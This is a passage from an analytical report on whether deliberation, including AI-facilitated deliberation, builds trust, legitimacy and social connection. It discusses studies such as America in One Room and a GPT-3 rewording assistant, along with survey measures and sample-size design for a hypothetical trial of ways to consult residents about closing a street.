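The best-known evidence that deliberation can make people feel warmer towards their opponents comes from an event that did not use AI. In September 2019, America in One Room brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, with human moderators. A control group of 844 people answered the same survey questions but stayed at home.

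Before and after the weekend, people rated each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest).

| | Before | After | Change | Change in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' rating of Republicans | 19.5 | 32.6 | +13.1 | −0.7 |
| Republicans' rating of Democrats | 20.2 | 34.6 | +14.5 | −0.4 |
| Democrats' rating of their own party | 71.4 | 73.9 | +2.6 | −0.8 |
| Republicans' rating of their own party | 67.3 | 65.8 | −1.4 | −0.5 |

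Fishkin and colleagues call these effects large compared with those of other attempts to reduce hostility between the parties, which seems right. But participants still rated their own party about twice as warmly as the other one. They also filled in the final questionnaire just before leaving, after three days together.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) shows that, at the start, the control group had more people with no education beyond high school (by 11 percentage points), more white people (by 8 points) and slightly more conservative views than the participants. These differences probably don't explain the result, because the two groups began with similar feelings about the other party and were about equally likely to think that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. It is harder to rule out that people willing to fly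 to Dallas to discuss politics with strangers are unusually easy to win over.

People with the most extreme policy views seemed to warm the most to the other party. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a video by the research team, highlights Republicans whose rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29. That figure comes from ten people. A rating of 5 has little room to fall, so some of the rise might have happened anyway, and the researchers' table for these subgroups has no control group to check against. The equivalent rise among Democrats, from 8 to 24, is more reliable because it is based on 38 people.

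When the researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, about ten months later, participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had disappeared. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that the presidential campaign revived the hostility. The weekend seems to have had a more lasting effect on how participants saw themselves as citizens. They were still following the campaign more closely than the control group, and were more likely to think their own opinions worth listening to.

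The researchers point out that a consultation can succeed even if its effects fade, because its purpose is to find out what people think after considering an issue properly. That's a fair defence of Deliberative Polling as a source of advice, but it is less comforting to a town that hoped for better relations between neighbours. The people in Dallas went home to different parts of the country, but the shopkeeper would keep running into the cyclists, which could either sustain the goodwill or erode it.

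### When software runs the room

Do people warm to each other as much when software moderates? The 2021 climate discussion on the Stanford platform was a direct successor to the Dallas event. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 propositions. Majorities of Republicans came to support "serious action" on greenhouse gases, and Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants.

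However, the study measures polarization as the distance between the parties' average policy positions, and none of its three hypotheses is about how the parties feel about each other. People can move closer on nuclear power and still dislike each other as much as before, so the result can't substitute for the thermometer ratings from Dallas.

Comparisons between human and automated moderation have the same limitation. Gelauff and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison in Japan, in which people in an automated online discussion were about as satisfied as people who had discussed a comparable topic in person. The two discussions were separate events, so differences between the participants could have hidden an advantage for either format. There were also early signs that men and women took part more equally online, which matters here because equal status is one of Allport's conditions.

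A trial in Finland has a stronger design. Researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, on an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Comparing the two online groups isolates the effect of replacing the moderator, and comparing the two human-moderated groups isolates the effect of meeting online. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A 2026 study in Nepal, which used audio only, had mostly similar results. Gelauff and colleagues report these trials' results for opinions but not for connection, though the Finnish design would suit a study of connection well.

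LLM facilitators have so far shown little sign of bringing people closer. In the charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues, group members felt about equally heard with and without an LLM facilitator, but they were strangers who already got on well, so there was almost no room for improvement. There is more room when people are arguing about guns.

### Rewording an argument about guns

For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who did not. Each pair argued by text. In some pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI.

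Before the writer sent a message, the assistant offered three rewordings that kept the writer's position. It did this at the first message longer than four words and then on every other turn. One rewording restated the partner's point to show that the writer had understood it, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original. Writers accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

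The partners of people with an assistant benefited most. If the assistant had intervened at least once, partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they had felt "heard and understood". They also scored 2.5 points higher on what Argyle and colleagues call democratic reciprocity, meaning respect for people on the other side of the gun debate in general and willingness to see things from their perspective. In chats that ran to full length, with four interventions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. The people using the assistant did not rate the conversation any higher, but their reciprocity rose by about as much as their partners'. The assistant made no difference to anyone's views on gun laws.

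The 6-point figure warrants some caution because only 44% of participants were in chats that reached full length. Argyle and colleagues compared these participants with people whose unassisted chats lasted as long, which is fair only if the assistant did not affect who stayed. If its interruptions had driven away the most irritable people, the remaining pairs would have looked friendlier for that reason alone. The researchers' checks, of which there were several, support their assumption.

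It's less clear what the partners were responding to. Someone who reads "I can see you care a lot about this issue" may feel understood by a person who only clicked on a sentence that GPT-3 wrote. The sender did choose that sentence, and a human mediator might have coached them to say the same thing. But social connectedness includes being able to understand other people, and the experiment measured whether people felt understood, not whether their partners could have explained their views correctly.

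Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no evidence that the effects had persisted. I doubt that GPT-3's prose was the main problem, though a newer LLM would write better suggestions.

 A whole weekend of conversation in Dallas wore off too, and these chats averaged 12 messages.

### Contact that AI might displace

Some advocates of citizens' assemblies worry that AI will take over the part of deliberation that connects people. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* compares the skills of deliberation to muscles, which weaken without exercise. These skills include listening, tolerating conflict and feeling the weight of other people's experiences. On this view, participants lose almost nothing when AI transcribes or translates, and a little practice when it writes a first-pass summary. But giving AI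 the emotional work of encountering another person "removes the very activity that makes the exercise deliberation".

DemocracyNext borrows the scientist David Krakauer's test of whether people keep a skill after a tool is taken away. People who train on an abacus, for example, can still do arithmetic without it. DemocracyNext admits that few deliberation tools have been tested this way, so its verdicts are mostly reasoned guesses. Researchers could easily test the gun-control assistant by switching it off after several assisted chats and counting how often people still restated their opponent's point.

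DemocracyNext also includes facilitation among the tasks that AI should not take over, which seems too sweeping. On the Stanford platform, participants talk to each other and vote on when to move on, so they arguably do more of the facilitating than they would with a human moderator. Roy and colleagues set a better limit by ruling out AI that diminishes or cuts off direct conversation between people. For groups too hostile to meet productively, they suggest a halfway step in which each group records its own conversation and the two then exchange excerpts.

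The main reply to the worry about displacement is that most people don't currently have such discussions. Everyday political talk is mostly between people who already agree. DemocracyNext itself counts just over 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar events worldwide. Assuming an average of 100 members each, about 100,000 people have taken part.

This reply works for video rooms, which create conversations that would not otherwise have happened. It is weak for tools that only collect opinions, because their users don't talk to anyone. Suppose the council replaces a public meeting of 150 people with an online form that 5,000 people fill in. Far more residents have a say, but they no longer talk to one another. If the council keeps the meeting and adds the form, no contact is lost. If it put the 5,000 people in 500 video rooms of ten, all of them would meet someone.

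### Talk without politics

Participants in Dallas spent three days eating and working on a shared task with strangers, while the control group stayed at home. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of spending time together. A third group that went to the same hotel to cook together or plan a charity event could have helped distinguish the two. If that group had warmed to the other political party just as much, a council that mainly wanted better relations on Mill Street could hold a street party instead of organizing a deliberation.

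The gun-control experiment has a similar gap. Its control pairs also argued about guns, so it isolates the effect of the rewordings but doesn't show whether arguing about guns brings people closer than talking about something uncontroversial would.

Nearly all of this evidence also comes from questionnaires, and what people report may not match what they do. It would be more informative to know whether, a month after the Mill Street discussion, the shopkeeper and the cyclists had spoken again, and whether either side had attended the next meeting.

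## What to measure

If a council announces that an AI-supported discussion "raised trust by 12%", residents may now trust the council more, but they may only have liked the software, or the people who disliked it may have left before the questionnaire arrived. Those commissioning a study can prevent most of this confusion by choosing the measures before anyone takes part, and anyone judging the results can check what the researchers asked, whom they asked and when.

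### Survey questions with a track record

The easiest way to measure institutional trust is to use a question from existing large surveys, because a council can then compare its residents with other people. The OECD asks "how much do you trust the national government?" on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). It asks the same about local government, which is the version a council needs. Researchers should report the average answer as well as the share answering 6 or more, the OECD's headline measure, because the share alone can mislead. If ten residents all move from 5 to 6, the share rises from 0% to 100%, but if they all move from 0 to 5, it stays at 0%.

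Interviewers for the European Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, also use a scale from 0 to 10. They ask how much people trust their parliament, legal system, police, politicians and political parties. Zavala Rojas (2012), in *Evaluation of the concepts Trust in institutions and Trust in authorities*, tested whether these answers add up to a single "political trust" and concluded that they don't. Answers about politicians and parties went together closely, answers about parliament and the legal system went together more loosely, and the police fitted neither pair. Zavala Rojas then estimated how much of the variation in each pair's total was real:

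quality = 1 − (error variance / total variance)

Measurement quality ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 for questions about politicians and parties, depending on the country and year, but only from 0.63 to 0.89 for questions about parliament and the legal system. At a quality of 0.74, about a quarter of the variation between people is noise, and a true effect of 0.20 SD would be measured as about 0.17. Fitzgerald (2024) notes that the answers about parliament, parties and politicians can be merged into one score per country. This is useful for tracking a country over time, but a trial should analyse the answers separately, because a discussion about one street might change what residents think of their councillors but not of the council.

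People's answers to trust questions are fairly stable. In the Swiss Household Panel, 58% of people gave an answer about the federal government within one point of the answer they had given 19 years earlier. In a Dutch panel, answers about politicians moved by an average of 1.1 points in 13 months and 1.5 points in 12 years. Much of this movement is probably noise, since answers moved nearly as much in about one year as in twelve. Dutch voters whose party lost its place in government dropped about one point in trust, and the drop faded after a year or so. If a two-hour discussion seems to raise trust in the council by two points, the most likely explanation is a flaw in the study.

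Political efficacy, a person's sense that they can influence politics, needs separate questions. The OECD asks people about having a say, and the European Social Survey asks the same question with five answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". The OECD also asks, "How confident are you in your own ability to participate in politics?" A shy resident who learns to speak up in a discussion should become more confident, but she has no reason to think she has more of a say unless the council listens.

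Perceived legitimacy has no standard question, but Perrault and Zhang (2019), in *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity*, used a four-item scale for procedural fairness. After a three-week online deliberation about population policy in Singapore, participants rated statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). One was that everyone had "equal opportunities to express our opinions", and another was that the others "gave a fair consideration to what I thought". The scale's Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the answers to a set of items go together, was 0.87. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, alpha is roughly:

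α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of related survey items. Four items that correlate with each other at 0.6 have an alpha of 0.86, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, the five statements about abiding by decisions had an alpha of 0.93. The three about feeling heard had an alpha of only 0.55, which implies an average correlation of about 0.29.

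A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures the right thing. Perrault and Zhang's "policy legitimacy" scale has an alpha of 0.85, but it measures whether people think citizen deliberation is a good way to make policy, not whether they think people ought to accept a particular decision. The Mill Street items would be better if they named the decision, as in "The council reached its decision to close Mill Street fairly" and "People who opposed the closure should accept it". A pilot would have to test that wording. The researchers should report the losers' answers separately, because fairness ratings partly reflect agreement with the authorities. In Singapore, groups made up mainly of people who agreed with government policy rated fairness at 3.85, compared with 3.55 for groups made up mainly of people who disagreed.

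The best-known scale for social connectedness may be too stable to measure the effect of deliberation. Richard Lee and Steven Robbins published the Social Connectedness Scale in 1995. It has eight statements, such as "I feel disconnected from the world around me", each with six possible answers. Its internal consistency (alpha) was 0.91, and scores two weeks apart correlated at 0.96. The scale measures a lasting sense of belonging, which one evening's discussion will hardly change.

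The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, which Arthur Aron and colleagues introduced in 1992, suits a trial better. People see seven pairs of circles, from barely touching to almost completely overlapping, and pick the pair that best shows how close they are to someone. Answers two weeks apart correlated at about 0.83. A trial could ask how close people feel to "people who wanted a different decision about Mill Street". Fulay and colleagues asked a question of this kind about "the other participants". Their display of interviewees' views raised answers to that question by 0.48 SD and agreement with a statement about feeling connected by 0.82 SD, so the measured effect on "connection" can depend heavily on the question.

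### How questionnaires mislead

Participants who enjoyed an evening paid for by the council may give the answers they think the organisers want. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth measured this tendency in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018) by hinting to some people that the researchers expected a high result and to others that they expected a low one. The hints made the two groups' behaviour differ by 0.13 SD on average. This is small beside the 0.71 SD effect on trust that Fulay and colleagues found, but it could account for much of a modest rise in trust in a council. It helps to have an outside organisation send the questionnaire and to include a question that the discussion shouldn't affect, such as one about trust in the courts. If trust in the courts rises as much as trust in the council, people are probably just trying to please the organisers.

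Surveying participants only minutes after a discussion causes another problem. They still feel goodwill that may fade, as it did after the weekend in Dallas. The council also hasn't yet responded to their advice, so they can say what they expect of it but not how they judge its response. Researchers should therefore survey them again after a month, after the council has responded, and after a year.

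Researchers and press offices can also mistake trust in a process for trust in government. The "trust" score in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues combines three statements about the votes and the process, such as "I think the votes on these proposals were well-informed". None is about a public institution, so the result can't support a headline about trust in government. The distinction matters even when a real government is involved. In Boulianne's study of a six-day deliberation on climate change, participants came to trust the government's decisions on climate more, but their general political trust did not rise.

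With enough questions, some answers will change by chance. Fulay and colleagues corrected for this among the individual items within each outcome, but not across their 18 outcomes. The display's effect had a p-value below .05 on 11 of the 18. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni, divides .05 by the number of tests, which gives .0028 here. Seven effects meet that threshold, including those on trust in the outcomes and feeling connected. The effect on respect for political opponents in general does not, but it would remain significant under a milder correction. A study that names one main outcome in advance avoids most of this problem.

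When people leave early, a tool can appear to have an effect that it doesn't have. Suppose 100 residents join an AI-supported discussion, 100 join an ordinary one, and 60 in each are satisfied. Everyone in the ordinary discussion answers the questionnaire, so satisfaction is 60%. In the AI-supported one, 20 of the 40 dissatisfied people quit because the software annoys them. Satisfaction among those who remain is 60 out of 80, or 75%, even though the software didn't make anyone more satisfied.

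Losses on this scale are common. In the charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues, 204 of the 258 people who joined the first experiment finished it, as did 675 of the 796 who joined the second. When one person left, the whole group of three dropped out of the data. In Singapore, 510 of the 2,006 people who answered the opening survey went on to the discussion. By then, people under 40 made up 55% of participants but 28% of the population. Researchers should try to question everyone they assigned to a discussion, including those who left, and report how many people left each version of the discussion.

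### What people do with their time and money

Whether people return is the simplest behavioural measure. A month later, the organisers invite everyone they originally assigned, including people who dropped out, to another discussion of the same kind. If 30 of 100 people from the AI-supported version return and 45 of 100 from the ordinary one, good ratings on the day are weaker evidence of trust. The payment must be the same for both groups and preferably small. Some people may return because they are furious, so the researchers should also ask people why they came.

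Researchers can measure losers' consent by making it cost money to accept a decision. For example, they could give each participant £10 and let groups vote on whether every member should pay £3 towards cycle racks. In groups where the vote passes, the members who voted against it decide privately whether to pay, with no penalty for refusing. If 55 of 100 losers pay after one kind of discussion and 40 of 100 after another, the difference is better evidence of consent than a promise to "adhere" to a hypothetical decision. Some people will pay out of generosity, but random assignment should spread them evenly between the two kinds of discussion.

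Economists measure trust between people with an investment game that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. One player receives $10 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenters triple whatever she sends, and the stranger decides how much to return. In the original experiment, players sent a little over half on average. On Mill Street, the shopkeeper could play with an anonymous cyclist from her discussion. If people who had deliberated sent an average of £6 to someone on the other side of the dispute, and people who hadn't deliberated sent £4, the discussion would seem to have built some trust between the two sides. Some players should get a version in which the stranger can't return anything, because money sent in that version reflects kindness alone.

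The game measures trust between residents, not trust in the council. To measure trust in the council, researchers could ask participants to divide a real sum between a fund the council runs and an independent charity with the same purpose. This method is less well tested than the game, and people might favor the charity because they like it, so the change in the amount between discussions would be more informative than the amount itself.

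### Whether the process deserves trust

None of these measures shows whether the process treated people fairly. Researchers need the transcript and the final text for that.

**Share of talk.** In Singapore, the average participant wrote about 12 posts, but at least one person wrote 305 or more. That would have been at least 14% of the posts even in the busiest of the six forums, which had 94 people. Yet the average fairness score was well above the midpoint in every kind of group. A useful measure is the share of words that would have to be reassigned to other members for everyone to have spoken equally. If three members contribute 60%, 30% and 10% of the words, the figure is about 27%. This works better than the variance in message counts that Parisi and colleagues used, because doubling everyone's output quadruples the variance but leaves the shares unchanged.

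**Influence on the final text.** Before the discussion, each member privately writes down the point she most wants the group to consider. Afterwards, raters who don't know who wrote each point check whether the final statement includes it. Researchers can also have the software rewrite the statement without one member's contributions and see what changes. An LLM may word the statement differently each time, so researchers need several runs with those contributions and several without.

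**Accuracy for the minority.** Raters should measure the share of the minority's points that a summary keeps, because the overall share can hide omissions. Suppose eight supporters and two opponents of the closure make two points each. A summary that keeps 15 of the supporters' 16 points and one of the opponents' four has kept 80% of all points but only 25% of the opponents'. Raters should also count points that the summary attributes to people who never made them, since a summary could keep every real point and still invent an objection.

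**Shifts in the decision.** If support for closing the street rises from 50% to 53% in groups without a facilitator and from 50% to 61% in groups with one, the facilitator accounts for about 8 points. Members of a group influence one another, so the analysis should treat each group as one observation. It should also look at each option separately, since the charity experiments found shifts for individual charities without a change in overall agreement. A shift could be an improvement if the facilitator drew out an important fact. To check for steering, researchers can compare two facilitators with equally neutral instructions. If one moves groups towards closure and the other away from it, at least one is steering them.

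### The faithful-or-degraded test

An experiment can test whether trust is warranted by deliberately varying the quality of the process. Fulay and colleagues staged every result, so their experiment can't show whether people would have trusted an honest vote more. To test that, they would have needed to give some participants a real result.

A test with summaries could run like this:

1. Groups of five, each with one member in the minority, discuss Mill Street. Everyone privately records her most important point.
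2. The researchers prepare two summaries for each group. The faithful one includes every member's point. The degraded one replaces the minority's point with something vague, so "lorries unload at my back door before nine" becomes "some concerns about business". Length and tone stay the same.
3. A random half of the groups receive the faithful summary and the rest receive the degraded one.
4. Members say whether they would trust the summary to represent the group to the council.
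5. The researchers tell everyone which version they saw, show them the faithful one and ask again about trust in the process.

The council must only ever receive the faithful summaries, and participants should agree beforehand that the researchers may alter some of the material.

Fifty groups see each version of the summary, for a total of 200 majority members and 50 minority members per version. The table shows, for three invented results, how many people trust the summary before they learn which version they saw.

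| | Faithful summary | Degraded summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Good result** | | |
| Majority members | 150 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| Minority members | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Everyone | 74% | 48% |
| **Bad result** | | |
| Majority members | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Minority members | 35 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Everyone | 74% | 73% |
| **Mixed result** | | |
| Majority members | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
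| Minority members | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Everyone | 74% | 64% |

In the good result, trust falls when the summary gets worse, even among people whose own points were kept. In the bad result, people trust both versions about equally, so a high trust rating doesn't indicate a good summary. A council that ran only the faithful version would see 74% in either case and couldn't tell which result it had.

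The mixed result seems most likely, because people notice when their own point is missing but have little reason to check for anyone else's. If so, organisers should ask each member whether the summary includes her point, and show any objections to the whole group before the summary goes to the council.

It is also useful to measure trust after the debriefing, when it should fall among people who saw the degraded version. If it also falls sharply among those who saw the faithful version, they have probably realised that they couldn't have told the two versions apart, and it is reasonable for them to trust the process less for that reason.

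A larger trial could give half the groups links from each claim in the summary to the original comments. If the gap in trust between the two versions is 1 point without links and 20 points with them, the links help people judge the summary. If the gap stays at 1 point, the researchers should try a cruder degraded version, such as one that leaves out the opponents altogether. If people trust that version too, they are probably not reading the summary.

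## A worked trial against a background of falling trust

Suppose that 192 towns each have a street like Mill Street and must decide within a year whether to close it to through traffic. This section describes a hypothetical trial that randomly assigns each town a method of consulting its residents. The results are invented, but real trials of public participation have used most parts of the design.

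### Six ways to reach one decision

Each council first agrees to use whichever process it is assigned. Researchers then survey residents about the council and the street, sort the towns into 32 sets of six similar ones, and assign the processes by lot within each set.

| | Council publishes only its decision | Council also publishes a reasoned reply |
|---|---|---|
| Usual consultation (online form and public meeting) | 32 towns | 32 towns |
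| Human-run deliberation | 32 towns | 32 towns |
| AI-supported deliberation | 32 towns | 32 towns |

The reply goes through the main arguments residents made and explains which ones changed the council's mind and which didn't.

Comparing human-run deliberation with the usual consultation shows what deliberation adds. Comparing AI-supported with human-run deliberation shows the effect of the AI, as long as both use the same invitations, briefing papers, group sizes, hours and payments. Within each process, comparing towns that get a reply with towns that don't shows the effect of the reply, which Gordon expects to matter most.

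Comparing AI-supported deliberation with the usual consultation is misleading because it attributes the effect of deliberation itself to the software. If trust in the council were 34% after the usual consultation, 39% after human-run deliberation and 38% after AI-supported deliberation, a supplier could truthfully advertise a 4-point gain, even though human facilitators would have produced a 5-point gain.

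Some researchers already use intermediate groups of this kind. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on a policy with an AI before discussing it, some followed written instructions for reflecting, and some did neither. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared deliberating about immigration in public with deliberating about it alone, among several hundred constituents of two US senators. If reading the briefing paper at home raised trust as much as an evening of discussion, a council could save the cost of holding the discussion.

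In a trial in Kenya, most of the gain in perceived fairness appeared without structured discussion. Touchton and Grillos (2026), in *Designing Local Democracy for Health*, randomly assigned 200 villages to three ways of choosing a health project worth about $1,000. The process was called fair by 68% of residents where researchers picked the top-ranked project in a household survey, 84% where residents voted at a public meeting, and 91% where they held a structured discussion before voting. In villages outside the trial, where officials decided as usual, the figure was 44%. Of the 47-point difference between deliberation and usual practice, 24 points appeared with the survey alone, another 16 with the meeting and vote, and the last 7 with discussion. The first 24 points may not all come from consultation, because the research team also arranged delivery of the projects within six months and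 held a ceremony at each one.

Parisi and colleagues left human facilitators out of the charity experiments partly because hiring them is expensive. That is reasonable for five-minute chats, which nobody would hire a facilitator to run. But a town deciding about a street could hire one, so *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) is right to propose trained moderators as the baseline for testing AI mediation. The trial would need many facilitators, because with only a few, the results would partly reflect their individual skill.

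The researchers also have to choose between giving each town the same number of places and giving each the same budget. Suppose £20,000 pays for 50 places with human facilitators or 500 with AI (invented figures). Offering 50 places in every town would isolate the effect of the AI but ignore its main attraction, which is that more people can take part at the same cost. Equal budgets would show a council what it gets for its money, but the researchers couldn't tell whether better results came from the software or from the larger number of participants.

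### Why a loss can be a gain

Suppose a national scandal breaks during the trial. Beforehand, 40% of residents trust their council in every group of towns. Afterwards, the figure is 37% in towns that deliberated and 34% in towns that used the ordinary consultation. The estimated effect of deliberation is the difference between the two changes:

(37 − 40) − (34 − 40) = −3 + 6 = +3 points

A before-and-after study of the deliberating towns would show a 3-point loss of trust, and councils might abandon a process that had halved the decline. The error can also make a tool look better than it is. If trust had risen by 6 points in the ordinary towns and by 3 in the deliberating ones, the same study would show a 3-point gain, even though trust would have risen 3 points more without the process.

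One comparison town is not enough. If its mayor is arrested during the trial, the resulting difference in trust will look like an effect of the AI in the other town. With dozens of towns in each group, events such as arrests and factory closures tend to even out, and the remaining imbalance widens the margin of error.

Researchers can also randomise people within a town, so that the treatment and comparison groups live under the same council. Chirikure, Azzam and Humphreys did this in *Direct Inclusion in Municipal Decision-Making*, a study of 24 Lebanese municipalities where five of the 15 members of each local task force were randomly selected residents. War and municipal elections disrupted the project, but the comparison group, made up of interested residents who did not get a place, lived through the same events. Without that group, a before-and-after survey of the members would have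 been almost useless.

### How many people, and how many towns

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. To compare the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here *d* is the effect in SDs, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from 80% power. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample. Detecting an effect of 0.71 SD, which Fulay and colleagues found for trust in the outcomes of a vote, takes only 32 people per group, but detecting 0.10 SD takes 1,570. Planning around 0.71 SD would be unwise here because that effect was on trust in a vote people had taken part in minutes earlier, and trust in a council changes much less easily.

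The formula assumes that each answer is independent. Residents of one town share a council and its potholes, so their answers resemble each other. The within-town correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in trust that lies between towns. If researchers survey *m* people in each town, they must multiply the sample by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 50 people per town and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, so a seemingly negligible correlation doubles the sample.

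| Effect to detect | People per group if answers were independent | People per group, 50 per town | Towns per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 SD | 32 | 62 | 2 |
| 0.20 SD | 393 | 778 | 16 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | about 3,100 | 63 |
| 0.02 SD | about 39,000 | about 78,000 | about 1,550 |

The first row should not tempt anyone to run a trial with two towns per group, because the formula is unreliable with so few.

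The correlation has to be assumed until someone measures it. Touchton and Grillos assumed 0.10 for Kenyan villages, and at that value detecting an effect of 0.10 SD takes 186 towns per group, compared with 63 at a correlation of 0.02. Surveying more people in each town helps only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.02, surveying 200 people per town would reduce the number needed to 40 towns and 8,000 interviews per group, but even surveying everyone would not reduce it below 32 towns.

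The illustrative trial has 64 towns for each process, enough to detect a difference of 0.10 SD, or about 5 percentage points when trust is near 40%. It would often miss the 3-point gain in the scandal example, which needs about 158 towns per group. The difference between AI and human facilitation may well be even smaller, since Tessler and colleagues report that participants rated the two about equally on several measures. If there is no difference, the trial could usually rule out that AI lowers trust by more than 0.10 SD, which is more useful to a council than "no significant effect". Testing whether AI makes more difference when the council replies would take four times as many towns, because that test compares one difference with another.

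*The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) recommends two inexpensive improvements: surveying people both before and after the treatment, and combining several questions into one score. If people's scores before and after correlate at *r*, adjusting for the first survey multiplies the required sample by about 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the required sample from 1,570 people to about 800.

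Drop-outs, by contrast, increase the number of groups a trial needs to recruit. Parisi and colleagues used a formula for comparing each group of three with itself in different rounds, which gives a requirement of 86 groups for their first experiment. The experiment started with that many, but only 68 finished. Researchers who expect to lose a fifth of their groups need to recruit a quarter more than the formula requires.

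### When most residents never take part

The last row of the table is the realistic case for many town-wide surveys. Suppose 1,000 of a town's 20,000 adults join the discussion and their trust in the council rises by 0.4 SD, which would be a fine result. If nobody else's trust changes, the town's average moves by:

0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 SD

Detecting an effect this small takes about 39,000 people per group before allowing for clustering. No country is likely to offer 1,550 towns per group for a trial of facilitation software, so finding no change in a town-wide survey wouldn't mean that participants had gained nothing.

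Wider participation quickly reduces the problem. If 40% of adults joined and gained as much, the average would rise by 0.16 SD, and 25 towns per group would be enough. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) compared two ways of choosing development projects in 49 Indonesian villages. Some villages held meetings that about 48 people attended, and others held a vote in which 79% of eligible adults took part. Villagers were much more satisfied after the votes, even with the main project, although its type did not differ between votes and meetings. Olken could detect this by surveying only five households per village because the effect was large and most adults had taken part in the votes.

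The other possibility is that the effect spreads to people who don't take part. The survey must therefore include randomly chosen residents, whether or not they have heard of the consultation. Wu, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China*, surveyed 7,851 residents of 39 communities in one Chinese city. In 19 of these, the local government had invited people to deliberate and vote on the community's budget. Six months after the start, residents' sense of voice there was about 0.24 SD stronger.

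They also saw more need for improvement in the central government than residents elsewhere, and about the same need in local government. Yet they were more satisfied with the country's policies. Having a say seems to have raised their expectations, and asking only about trust would not have shown this. People in an authoritarian state may answer such questions cautiously, though that should affect both groups.

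Telling people about a process affects their trust less than inviting them to take part. *Does Citizen Participation in Budget Allocation Pay* (2022) reports a survey experiment in Buenos Aires in which information about the city's participatory budget and what it had produced changed political trust only marginally. The effects were larger among people who had thought poorly of the local government. The researchers in the illustrative trial should therefore expect a press release to have little effect and plan their sample around the people who receive invitations.

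### Inviting people by lot

In each deliberating town, the researchers draw two random lists of residents, invite everyone on the first list and survey both lists. They then compare everyone invited, whether or not they attended, with everyone on the second list, which keeps the groups alike. If they counted only attendees, the first group would again be skewed towards keen people.

If 20% of those invited attend and the invited group's average trust ends up 0.08 SD higher, the effect on attendees is 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4 SD. This calculation assumes that the letter doesn't change the trust of people who stay at home. That is doubtful, since a resident might like being asked, or dislike reading that AI will summarise her comments.

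Low attendance increases the sample a trial needs, in inverse proportion to the square of the attendance rate. *Prompting Democracy*, the Italian trial of AI help with policy proposals, needs 393 users per group to detect an effect of 0.20 SD if everyone follows their assignment. Its planners assumed a compliance rate of 0.8, which raises the number to 614 per group (393 / 0.8²).

In Lebanon, only 45% of the residents surveyed said they would certainly or probably take part, and many who won a place never attended. Chirikure and colleagues still found that being offered a place raised the amount of money people allocated to their municipality by 12% of the comparison group's average. The estimated effect of attending was about two and a half times as large. Trust measured by survey questions did not rise. The researchers see this as a change in behaviour without a change in attitude, but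 people who have helped to plan a library may also want to fund it.

A placebo invitation, which Broockman and colleagues also recommend, requires far fewer invitations. Researchers invite half the people on the list to an evening about Mill Street and the other half to an evening about recycling, then compare the people who attend. Before accounting for clustering, an effect of 0.4 SD and 20% attendance would require about 500 invitations per group, compared with about 2,450 if the researchers compared everyone invited. The comparison is fair only if the same kinds of people attend both evenings. A letter headed "Mill Street" would attract more shopkeepers, so both letters should describe the topic only as "a local issue". Both should also disclose the AI.

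Randomising only within a town can miss effects that spread beyond the participants. If participants persuade their neighbours that the council listens, trust rises among both invited and uninvited residents, and comparing the two groups shows no effect. The illustrative trial therefore randomises towns as well as residents, so that researchers can also compare uninvited residents with residents of towns that kept the usual consultation. *The Impact of Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Resilience* used six German electoral districts to compare 435 constituents who met their members of parliament in citizens' assemblies with a control group of more than 2,000. That design suits a study of effects on participants, but six districts are too few to compare several ways of running the assemblies.

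### Introducing the tool one group of towns at a time

A national association of councils may want every town to have the tool eventually. It could run a stepped-wedge trial, in which all the towns start with their usual process and switch to the tool at randomly assigned times. The table shows invented trust figures for three equal groups of towns, assuming that trust falls by 2 points every six months and that the tool adds 3 points. Figures in bold are from after a group has switched.

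| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 40% | **41%** | **39%** | **37%** |
| Second group | 40% | 38% | **39%** | **37%** |
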